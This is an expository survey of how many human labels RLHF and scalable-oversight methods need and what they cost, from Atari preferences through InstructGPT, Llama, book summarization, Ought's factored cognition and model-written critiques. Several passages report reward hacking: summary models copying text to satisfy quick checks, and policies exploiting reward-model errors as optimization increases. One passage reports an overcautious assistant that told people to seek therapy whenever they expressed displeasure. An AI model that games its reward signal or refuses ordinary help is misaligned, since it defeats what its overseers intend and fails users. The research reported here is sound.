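The evidence for asking people about the most uncertain cases is mixed. In 2017, choosing the pairs of clips on which reward models disagreed most led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement from this method and went back to random choice. Lee and colleagues found that it helped on their most complex walking task but not on two simpler ones. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes it as standard practice.

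Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, offer a likely explanation. A reward model can be very uncertain about situations that no good policy would ever reach, and labels spent there are wasted. Their method, SURE, gives each unlabeled case a score:

score = ρ × σ²/(1 + σ²)

The σ term measures the reward model's uncertainty about a case. The ρ term is larger when the agent can get from that case to situations the current model rates highly, and it gives ordinary cases a little weight because those ratings may be wrong. The method labels a batch of 64 cases, retrains the model, and scores the remaining cases again.

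They tested it on fixed records of behavior from which they had removed the rewards. This table gives the share of the record that each method had to label to reach 90% of the performance possible with every reward known:

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 0.09% | 2.52% | 2.70% |
| Medium maze | 0.12% | 1.47% | 1.79% |
| Two-legged running robot | 0.45% | 0.59% | 2.65% |

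Choosing by uncertainty alone worked nearly as well as SURE for the robot but barely better than random choice in the mazes. In the large maze, SURE needed about 30 times fewer labels than random choice, roughly 3,600 instead of 108,000, but used about 20 times more computation. The saving was much smaller for reaching 80% of full performance with the robot, which required labeling 0.30% of the record with SURE and 0.36% with random choice.

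No one labeled anything by hand in these tests. Each label was the exact reward for a single step, which is more informative than a person's choice between two clips, and the record was fixed. The result is good evidence that choosing the right cases to label can reduce the number of labels needed, but weaker evidence about how many hours a person would save when the policy keeps changing during training.

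### What the 2017 method cost

Christiano and colleagues worked out the cost of one Atari game, pricing the labor at the US minimum wage:

| Figure | One Atari game |
|---|---|
| Number of judgments | about 5,000 |
| Time per judgment | 3–5 seconds |
| Pay per hour | about $7.25 |
| Share of total cost | about 59% ($36 of labor and $25 of computing) |

A robot task with 700 labels would cost about $6 in labor at the same rate. The totals leave out the researchers' time, including time spent writing instructions.

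Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as the labor. That conclusion depends on the price of a label. Zhang and colleagues report dividing the number of labels by 30 while multiplying computation by 20, which saves money only if the labels originally cost at least about 20 times as much as the computing. If the same ratios held for the Atari game, its total cost would rise from $61 to about $500. If each label cost $1.30, the price that Banerjee and colleagues give for comparing two chatbot answers, the total would instead fall from about $6,500 to about $700.

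## Preference labels for summaries and chat assistants

A person can compare two clips of an Atari game in a few seconds. Comparing two summaries takes longer, because the person has to read the original text as well as both summaries, and people often disagree about which is better. Each label therefore took more labor when researchers began applying the 2017 method to language models in 2019. Their reward models let a limited set of labels guide a much larger amount of training, but developers still needed new labels from people as their models improved.

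### Five thousand labels for style, sixty thousand for summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adapted the method to a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In two style tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two tasks, it had to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

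The researchers asked people to pick the best of four outputs, which spreads the time spent reading each article over more outputs. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's new outputs. Christiano had favored comparisons partly because they avoid this kind of problem. The reward model scores each output and predicts the person's choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the Atari work, but with four options instead of two. If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the model predicts a 48% chance that the person picks the first.

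The policy then trains on this score minus a penalty:

training reward = r − λ × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the policy now gives the output, p_old is the probability the original model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become ten times as likely gets a penalty of 2.3λ. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs natural and close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. In a test without the penalty, with a positive-sentiment classifier in place of people, the policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The average of log(p_new/p_old) over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model.

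For the style tasks, 5,000 labels were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text over the original model's text 86% to 88% of the time, and 10,000 or 20,000 labels gave similar results. Summarizing took 60,000 labels. Each training run had two million episodes, each producing one piece of text, so there were about 400 episodes per label for the style tasks and about 33 for summarizing.

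### Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues called their summary models "smart copiers". The models skipped greetings and other preamble, then mostly copied whole sentences, which made up 71% of the sentences they wrote about Reddit posts and 98% of those about news. Labelers preferred the models' summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers had wanted something better than copying. They suspected that labelers were checking for copied text, because that is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

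Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality limited their results, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem. Their labelers picked the same output as the researchers only 38% to 46% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

Collecting labels during training made quality harder to control. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, had to return answers quickly, and some of a poor worker's labels had already gone into the reward model by the time the company identified that worker. In one run, a programming error flipped the signs of the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that labelers would dislike as much as possible. Because the instructions told labelers to mark down sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep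 during the run and later suggested letting any labeler stop one.

The label count also understates the human work. Scale AI tested its workers on questions with known answers and threw out the labels of those who did badly. Ziegler and colleagues counted only the labels they used and noted that in a short run the uncounted work could easily exceed the work behind those labels.

A follow-up project at OpenAI spent much more effort on each label. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. After doing many comparisons themselves, they wrote instructions, put new labelers through paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before seeing the original post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss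 after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest workers.

On a sample that both groups judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77% on the comparisons where the researchers could test this. They usually asked only one person about each pair, to get more comparisons from the same number of hours.

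The resulting model was much better than the smart copiers. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate such summaries. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) A larger model trained on the Reddit labels also wrote good summaries of news articles, even though the researchers had collected no training labels for them.

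Stiennon and colleagues say the work took thousands of labeler hours, plus considerable time of their own. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, more than 20 times as long as a comparison of Atari clips. They paid labelers by the hour, and 2,000 hours would cost about $14,500 even at the US minimum wage. Training the larger policy against the reward model took about 320 GPU-days, which would cost about $13,400 at the rental price of $1.75 an hour given in *Balancing the Budget*. Actual wages and hours were probably higher, so the labels probably cost several times as much as that final training run.

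### InstructGPT and the cost of pretraining

The comparison looks different when the total includes pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the internet and books. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 was turned into InstructGPT, which follows written requests. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. Training it to imitate answers written by people took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training it against a reward model took 60, together under 2% of the computing used for pretraining.

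About 40 contractors supplied the human data. They wrote example answers, and for about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A person who ranks nine answers reads nine texts to settle 36 pairs, whereas judging each pair separately would mean reading 72. The pairs overlap, though, so they provide less information than 36 independent comparisons would. Nine answers can be put in 362,880 orders, so a full ranking conveys at most about 18 bits, compared with up to 36 bits for the independent comparisons. The reward model at first memorized the overlapping pairs, and the researchers fixed this by training on each ranking as a unit.

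Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the human data and the later training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. This seems plausible. If each ranking took half an hour, the 33,000 rankings would take about 16,500 hours, or a year's work for eight people, and cost about $500,000 at $30 an hour.

After that work, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training a larger model. InstructGPT could also often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although such examples were rare in its training data. The researchers showed this only with selected examples, but they thought it important because having people supervise a model on every task would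 cost too much.

The reward model also generalized to new people. It predicted the choices of labelers it had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in its training data. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, so this is weak evidence about anyone very different from them.

InstructGPT came closest to collecting all its labels in one round. Most of its comparisons used answers from models trained only to imitate people, and a smaller number used answers from policies already trained against a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues noted that labeling and training could be repeated indefinitely, and later projects repeated them many times.

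### Why old labels stopped being enough

Researchers collect new labels partly because the policy drifts away from the outputs used to train the reward model, as it did in the Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this mattered for language by comparing two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, people judged only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they also judged the policy's current outputs throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels so far. The researchers scheduled three quarters of the labels collected during training for the first half of the run.

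Online collection made no difference to the style tasks, because the original model's outputs were close enough to the goal. For Reddit summaries, people preferred the online policy 64% of the time according to the paper's results table, and 71% according to its introduction. The evidence is noisy, since in the same tests a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

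Constant labeling was also difficult to run. An error in any part of the system stopped everything, and the researchers couldn't easily tell which part was at fault. As a middle course, they recommended collecting a batch of labels, training a reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then collecting the next batch of labels on the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way, training successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 labels. About two thirds of the labels in the last batch involved a summary from a policy trained against the previous reward model. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, most batches repeated a comparison between the same two sources, and the results stayed roughly constant.

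The clearest evidence that new labels are worth more than old ones comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with an early model, then 52,000 with a version that wrote several replies and kept those the reward model scored highest. They made the last 22,000 with newly trained models, introduced roughly every week for about five weeks.

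They then trained two assistants that differed only in their labels. One learned from the 44,000 early comparisons, and the other from the same number drawn equally from all three stages. People clearly preferred the second. Since the number of labels was the same, the improvement must have come from which outputs people judged or from how well they judged them. The pool of workers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their work had probably improved.

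The other reason is that labels become less useful as models improve. A comparison between two poor answers is little help in learning to choose between two good ones. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the weekly updates. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, describes collecting over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the models improved, a sharply rising share of the answers were nearly equal in quality, and the labelers found it harder to choose.

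Near-ties raise the cost of a useful label. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest possible preference, so more near-ties would mean paying for more comparisons that were never used to train the reward model. Meta's labelers became faster with practice, which offset some of the added cost. Banerjee and colleagues give a figure of $1.30 per comparison, so a million comparisons would cost $1.3 million.

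The projects compare as follows:

| Project | Human labels | Who labeled | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | 60,000 choices among four | Freelancers through Scale AI | Throughout training |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, on an hourly wage | In batches, for successive reward models |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Mostly before training against the reward model |
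| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons, including 44,000 for harmlessness | Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, paid by the task, and Upwork, often paid by the hour | In three stages, the last with weekly updates |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Over 1 million comparisons | Meta's annotators, in growing numbers | 14 weekly batches |

Labels can also be inadequate because they cover the wrong range of behavior. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of two. The reward model learned to recognize bad replies well but learned almost nothing about what makes a reply very good. An early assistant trained on these labels told people to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers reduced the problem by adding more requests for ordinary help to the training data, and they planned to collect new labels by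 having workers choose the best reply.

### How far a policy can follow its reward model

The therapy advice is an example of overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect by training several policies against one reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the original policy. People liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavier training, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries people liked least.

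Bai and colleagues used a test for reward model exploitation that needs no new human judgments. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's particular mistakes. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The test can miss mistakes that both models share, and shared mistakes are likely when the models learn from the same workers.

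Measuring true quality across many policies requires a large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of outputs, then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

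They studied two ways of using a reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the original model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so the model itself needs no further training. The alternative is reinforcement learning, as in the other projects. Their formulas measure distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- best-of-n sampling: true quality = d × (α − β × d)
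- reinforcement learning: true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

True quality is the gold model's score, with the original model's score set to zero. The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the reward model's mistakes offset the gain. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

Bai and colleagues had already explained the square root for the early part of training. When a policy changes by a small amount, its reward changes in proportion to that amount, while the KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of that amount. Reward should therefore rise linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and they found that it roughly did. The terms with β describe how the line bends later.

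Each formula has a peak, which follows from setting its slope to zero:

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| True quality at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, so it depends only on n, the number of answers sampled.

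If α is 1 and β is 0.5, quality peaks at d = 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about six answers, and the gain is 0.5. Picking the best of about 150 gives d = 2 and a gain of 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0, so despite the extra computing, the result is no better than the original model's. With a better reward model, for which β is 0.25, quality peaks at the best of about 150, with a gain of 1.

### What the formulas imply for the number of labels

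Each reward model has a best amount of optimization, and optimizing past that point does harm. A developer who wants to optimize further needs a better reward model. More labels are one way to get one, since they can raise α or lower β.

However, the formulas don't give the number of labels. Gao and colleagues varied it and found that its effect on α and β was "not as cleanly described" as the effect of the reward model's size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes their study as the closest earlier work and notes that it found no explicit law for the number of labels. A developer can fit the two coefficients after building a reward model but can't use them to calculate in advance how many labels to buy.

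Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend continued, gaining five more points beyond 64,000 labels would take about 23 times as many, or roughly 1.5 million. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points, as much as tripling the labels. More computing can therefore replace some human labeling, at least until the reward model is about as accurate as a single labeler, a level their largest models were beginning to approach.

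A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is only part of what matters, because a policy can exploit mistakes that barely affect the average. This is one reason Bai and colleagues' experiment with equal-sized datasets is informative. It suggests saving part of a fixed labeling budget for outputs the policy produces after some training.

Gao and colleagues' results also have limits. Their gold model isn't subject to fatigue or shifting standards, and it can't be tricked by copied sentences that are quick to check, as Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have been. The formulas also describe training against one fixed reward model, so they don't show how much further training a new batch of labels would allow.

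Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality under these methods rises and then falls, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits the curve well. The paper had no gold model to score the answers, so it used GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better. A quadratic curve in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fit almost as well, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

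### Labeling in later models

Meta kept collecting labels after Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. For each prompt, labelers compared answers from two models. As Llama 3 improved, Meta gave the labelers harder prompts in areas where the model still lagged.

The report also says that Meta trained each round's reward model on every label collected so far, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a reward model. Older comparisons were evidently still useful for teaching a model to tell good answers from bad ones, but less useful for improving the newest policy.

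In some projects, people now write fewer of the labels than they used to. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model judged harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process in which language models label pairs of answers using nearly the same written guideline as its human annotators, along with up to eight judged examples. Its developers replaced the weaker labeling models as stronger ones came out.

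## Summarizing whole books by splitting the task

Labelers needed about two minutes to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. Comparing two summaries of a novel takes much longer because the labeler has to know the novel. Labelers who read whole books for OpenAI in 2021 took over 12 hours per book on average. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had proposed methods in which AI assistants do parts of such a task, so that each judgment left to a person is small. OpenAI's book project tested this idea with human labelers.

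### Amplification and distillation

In their 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues describe a loop that involves a person, H, and a model, X:

1. H receives a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the answer and asks another. After a fixed number of these, H writes an answer to the original question. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
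3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of copies of X.
4. X learns to give the same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

Step 4 is the distillation. All four steps run side by side and repeat.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and X learns those answers too. Suppose H asks five subquestions each time, and X has become as good as one person working alone. H and five copies of X then do the work of six people. If X learns to match that team, the next team does the work of 31 people, and the one after that the work of 156. This assumes that distillation loses nothing and that the questions split cleanly.

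The person is still needed because there is no outside measure of a good answer. To compare two transit system designs, H might have copies of X estimate the costs, look for risks and identify which groups of riders each design would serve badly. H then decides how much each of these matters. X is supposed to learn those value judgments from how H combines the answers.

Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than a model that learns the whole task, since it only has to split questions and combine answers. But X's answers keep changing, so H has to supply new examples throughout training.

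A hand-written program took the place of H in their experiments, which used five mathematical puzzles. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after, for example, 12 shuffles. The program split this into two questions, asking where the item would be after six shuffles and then where an item in that position would be after six more. In another puzzle, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network.

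Amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the puzzle, while training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. At a minute per item, a person would have needed 400 hours to answer 24,000 calls and about 167,000 hours to provide ten million correct answers. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps than direct training and about twice as much computation per question.

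Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and they said the results gave no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world tasks at all. Developers would also have to prepare a set of training questions broad enough to include every subquestion that might come up, whereas the puzzles came with such a set.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed a method similar to amplification in which people judge results and don't have to produce answers. People first use ordinary reward modeling to train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, and those judgments train the next model, which can help them judge an even harder one.

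For the model that writes a fantasy novel, assistants would summarize the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can judge how well an assistant does them. For a model that writes research papers, the assistant would act as a peer reviewer.

At each level, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and the assistants do more. But the assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel's plot makes sense, training does nothing to prevent a nonsensical plot. Leike and colleagues suggested having one assistant list the aspects to check and another point out what the list omits, but left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next model.

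They thought that a model already effective at many real-world tasks may have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, in which case people would need to give much less feedback to convey what they want. But they also proposed searching for cases that fool the reward model and adding them to its training data, which they said might require more labels than anyone can afford. In a footnote, they estimated that annotating all films over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours in total, would cost about $50 million, at ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 an hour.

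Training the assistants also takes labor. Suppose it takes 10,000 hours, and the assistants then cut the time needed to judge a novel from 12 hours to half an hour. Training them would save labor overall only if the developer needed to judge more than about 870 novels. For 100,000 novels, it would save more than a million hours.

### A novel as a tree of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) described their method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* as a form of both proposals. Their models, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens (pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word) at a time, so a program cut each book into passages, usually at paragraph breaks. The model summarized every passage, then summarized those summaries in groups, and so on until one was left. It was also given as many earlier summaries from the same level as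 would fit, so that it had some idea of the story so far.

A novel of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens. With the sizes that Wu and colleagues used, it produces roughly this tree:

| Level | Summaries to write | Text that each one covers | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 220 | about 600 tokens (450 words) of the novel | 128 tokens |
| Groups | 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
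| Parts | 3 | up to 8 group summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | the 3 part summaries | 384 tokens |

The program always splits a book the same way, so nobody has to think of subquestions. People only have to show the model what a good summary looks like at any level. Wu and colleagues also left out the final distillation, which would have trained a single model to summarize a book directly, because that model would have had to take in the whole book.

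### What people labeled

As with InstructGPT, labelers first wrote example summaries and then compared pairs of summaries from the model. They started with the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book, moved on to the group summary made from those passages, and later worked on the whole tree. For the whole tree, the researchers chose a level at random and then a task on that level, so the few tasks near the top received a disproportionately large share of the labels.

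Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized. To judge a group summary, a person read about a dozen short summaries instead of the 5,000 words of the novel those summaries covered.

Labelers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage, another 4 to write a summary, and 1.5 to compare two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage with one another, which spread the reading time over three comparisons and lowered the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Across the whole project, writing a summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons.

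Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. Wu and colleagues calculated that the time spent on about 100,000 labels would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

That comparison is with summaries that people write. Splitting the task saves less time over judging whole-book summaries, because a person can judge many summaries after one reading. Someone who read a novel and then compared 30 pairs of summaries, at five minutes a pair, would spend 14.5 hours, or 29 minutes per comparison. That is six to nine times as long as a typical comparison in the tree. But 30 comparisons about one book would probably teach a model less than 30 comparisons about different books, so the real saving is likely somewhere between these figures.

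The saving also depends on checking only a sample. Judging one pair of summaries for each of the novel's 220 passages, at four minutes each, would take almost 15 hours, which is longer than reading the novel. Sampling worked because the model generalized well. A model trained with labels for only the first group of passages in each book and the summary of that group did about as well on whole books as one trained with labels from the entire tree.

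Once the model had learned the basics, comparisons were also a better use of people's time than written summaries. In a test on opening passages with a smaller model, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons gave about the same quality as 10,000 written summaries. At the measured speeds, the mixed set would take about 690 hours and the written summaries about 1,080. With twice as many labels, the mixed set was clearly better, even though a written summary can provide thousands of times as much information as a comparison.

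### How good the summaries were

To test the models on unfamiliar books, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The reading and writing alone took over 1,000 hours, because the researchers needed people who had read the books to judge whether splitting the task had worked.

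Labelers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 and over 15% a 5, scores they also gave to some human-written summaries. But the model's summaries were significantly worse on average than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events. Labelers reported that the model confused characters with one another and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

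Nonfiction was easier. All six nonfiction books were among the 11 whose model summaries had the highest average ratings.

### Mistakes that pass up the tree

The whole-book summaries were rated lower than the summaries at any single level because mistakes add up across levels. If one summary in 50 contained a serious mistake, the tree for a 100,000-word novel would contain about five such mistakes. Some would drop out as the text got shorter, but people judging the higher levels couldn't recognize the rest.

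Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. A man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance, but the passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. Someone judging the group summary would see only the proposal, so they would have to rate the group summary as accurate if it repeated the mistake.

Labelers also judged less reliably, and agreed with one another less often, when the lower-level summaries they were working from were hard to follow. Each round of training changed what the lower levels produced, so the higher levels always received text unlike what they had trained on. A change at one level could therefore make labels at another out of date.

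These problems may explain why labels from the whole tree didn't help. The last of the largest models trained on those labels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't rule out a programming error or chance as the cause.

The researchers had considered letting labelers consult the original text, with the model's summaries as a guide. Labelers could then have noticed that the proposal was really an invitation to dance. They decided against this at first because their models couldn't take in enough text, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' task harder. It would also have added reading time to many labels.

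Leading models can now process a whole novel at once, so they can summarize one without splitting the task into a tree. People read no faster than before, so the labor cost of judging the summary remains.

### Judgments that depend on the whole

A summary of a whole book can miss the main theme even when the summary of each part is good by the labelers' standards. A detail early in a mystery may turn out to matter only at the end, after the passage summary has left it out. Love or resentment may build up through many small moments, none important enough to include in the summary of its chapter. Debate has a similar difficulty when an argument is wrong but nobody can point to the faulty step.

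Wu and colleagues thought a model trained to choose how to split a book might do better than a fixed program, though they doubted this would solve every case. They considered it an open question which kinds of tasks people can usefully split.

### Splitting as skilled work

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied that question by having people do all the work. Ought (2018) called the approach factored cognition. It splits the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the whole problem.

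In Ought's early experiments, participants split a task into easier ones, gave these to others and used the results to finish the original task. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any interestingly complex task required an extremely large tree of work. Ought therefore switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers that experts had already produced.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two answers correctly described a critic's opinion of a music album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read it, but one was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and for each question a different judge decided which of the two replies to believe, by the same procedure.

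The trees grew large here too. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision. Ought concluded that finding good ways to split questions required focused work by a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic. It had hoped that these methods would emerge as participants tried to win.

Ought (2020) reported a simpler experiment in which an expert made claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews and supported each one with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

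In a test on 49 claims, 24 of them true, judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the procedure classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. But Ought chose the settings for combining the judgments after seeing the results, and other settings gave between 55% and 67%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

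One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and the evidence that they were older was scattered through the review. The experts' mistakes in building the argument contributed to 8 of the 12 cases in which the procedure rejected a true claim.

The fuller arguments took about 32 judgments per claim, for reviews that one person could read in about five minutes. Ought used short reviews to test a method meant for texts too long for any one judge, but the method would save labor only if the extra work grew much more slowly than the text. Wu and colleagues avoided most of this work because a program can cut a book at its paragraph breaks. But for a task such as comparing transit systems, somebody has to work out what to ask. One way to spare people that work is to have a model read a whole answer and write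 a critique of it.

### What the book project cost

| Figure | Book summaries, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Number of judgments | about 100,000, counting both written summaries and comparisons |
| Time per judgment | generally 3 to 5 minutes per comparison and 10 to 15 per written summary, but less for passages |
| Pay per hour | an hourly wage, amount not given |
| Share of total cost | not given |

The total depends on the mix of labels. If all 100,000 had been quick comparisons of passages, they would have taken 3,000 hours, and if all had been written summaries at 15 minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. At $30 an hour, the labor would have cost between $90,000 and $750,000. As with InstructGPT, that is probably a fraction of the cost of pretraining GPT-3.

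Collecting 100,000 comparisons between whole-book summaries would take about 48,000 hours and cost about $1.5 million if people made 30 comparisons each time they read a book. If they had to read a new book and write a summary for each label, it would take at least 1.3 million hours and cost $39 million.

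## Critiques written by models to help human evaluators

To find a flaw in an answer, a person may have to read all of it and the material behind it. Confirming a flaw that somebody has already pointed out often means looking in one place. If a model writes the critiques, people can spend their time on the easier job of confirming flaws. Researchers at OpenAI saw this as a first step towards recursive reward modeling.

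Critiques can save labor by helping a person reach the same judgment in less time. They may also help the person reach a better judgment in the same time, which saves labor when the alternative is to pay several people to judge each output.

### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the idea on summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a language model to imitate how people write these summaries, judge whether a summary has a flaw, and write critiques. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

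Labelers then wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques that they could adopt or edit. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

Labelers who were shown critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. On the model's own summaries, they found something wrong 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though the assisted labelers also found more serious ones.

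The labelers might have accepted bad critiques, so the people who had hidden the flaws checked the labelers' work. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it, and the share of valid critiques was about the same (71% and 73%).

The help made no appreciable difference to the time per summary. An earlier version of the experiment shows this most clearly:

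| Model critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

The gain in quality can still be measured in labor. If one unaided person finds a hidden flaw 27% of the time, and people miss flaws independently, at least one of two people will find it 1 − 0.73² = 47% of the time. One labeler with help therefore did about as well as two without. The true number of unaided labelers is probably higher, because people tend to miss the same subtle flaws.

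Saunders and colleagues pointed out that their task took at most about ten minutes, which left little time to save. In an earlier experiment on comparing summaries, evaluators worked faster with the model's critiques, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. In another test, highlighting the passages that a critique referred to saved a little under a minute. A simple program that highlighted the longest strings of text shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much.

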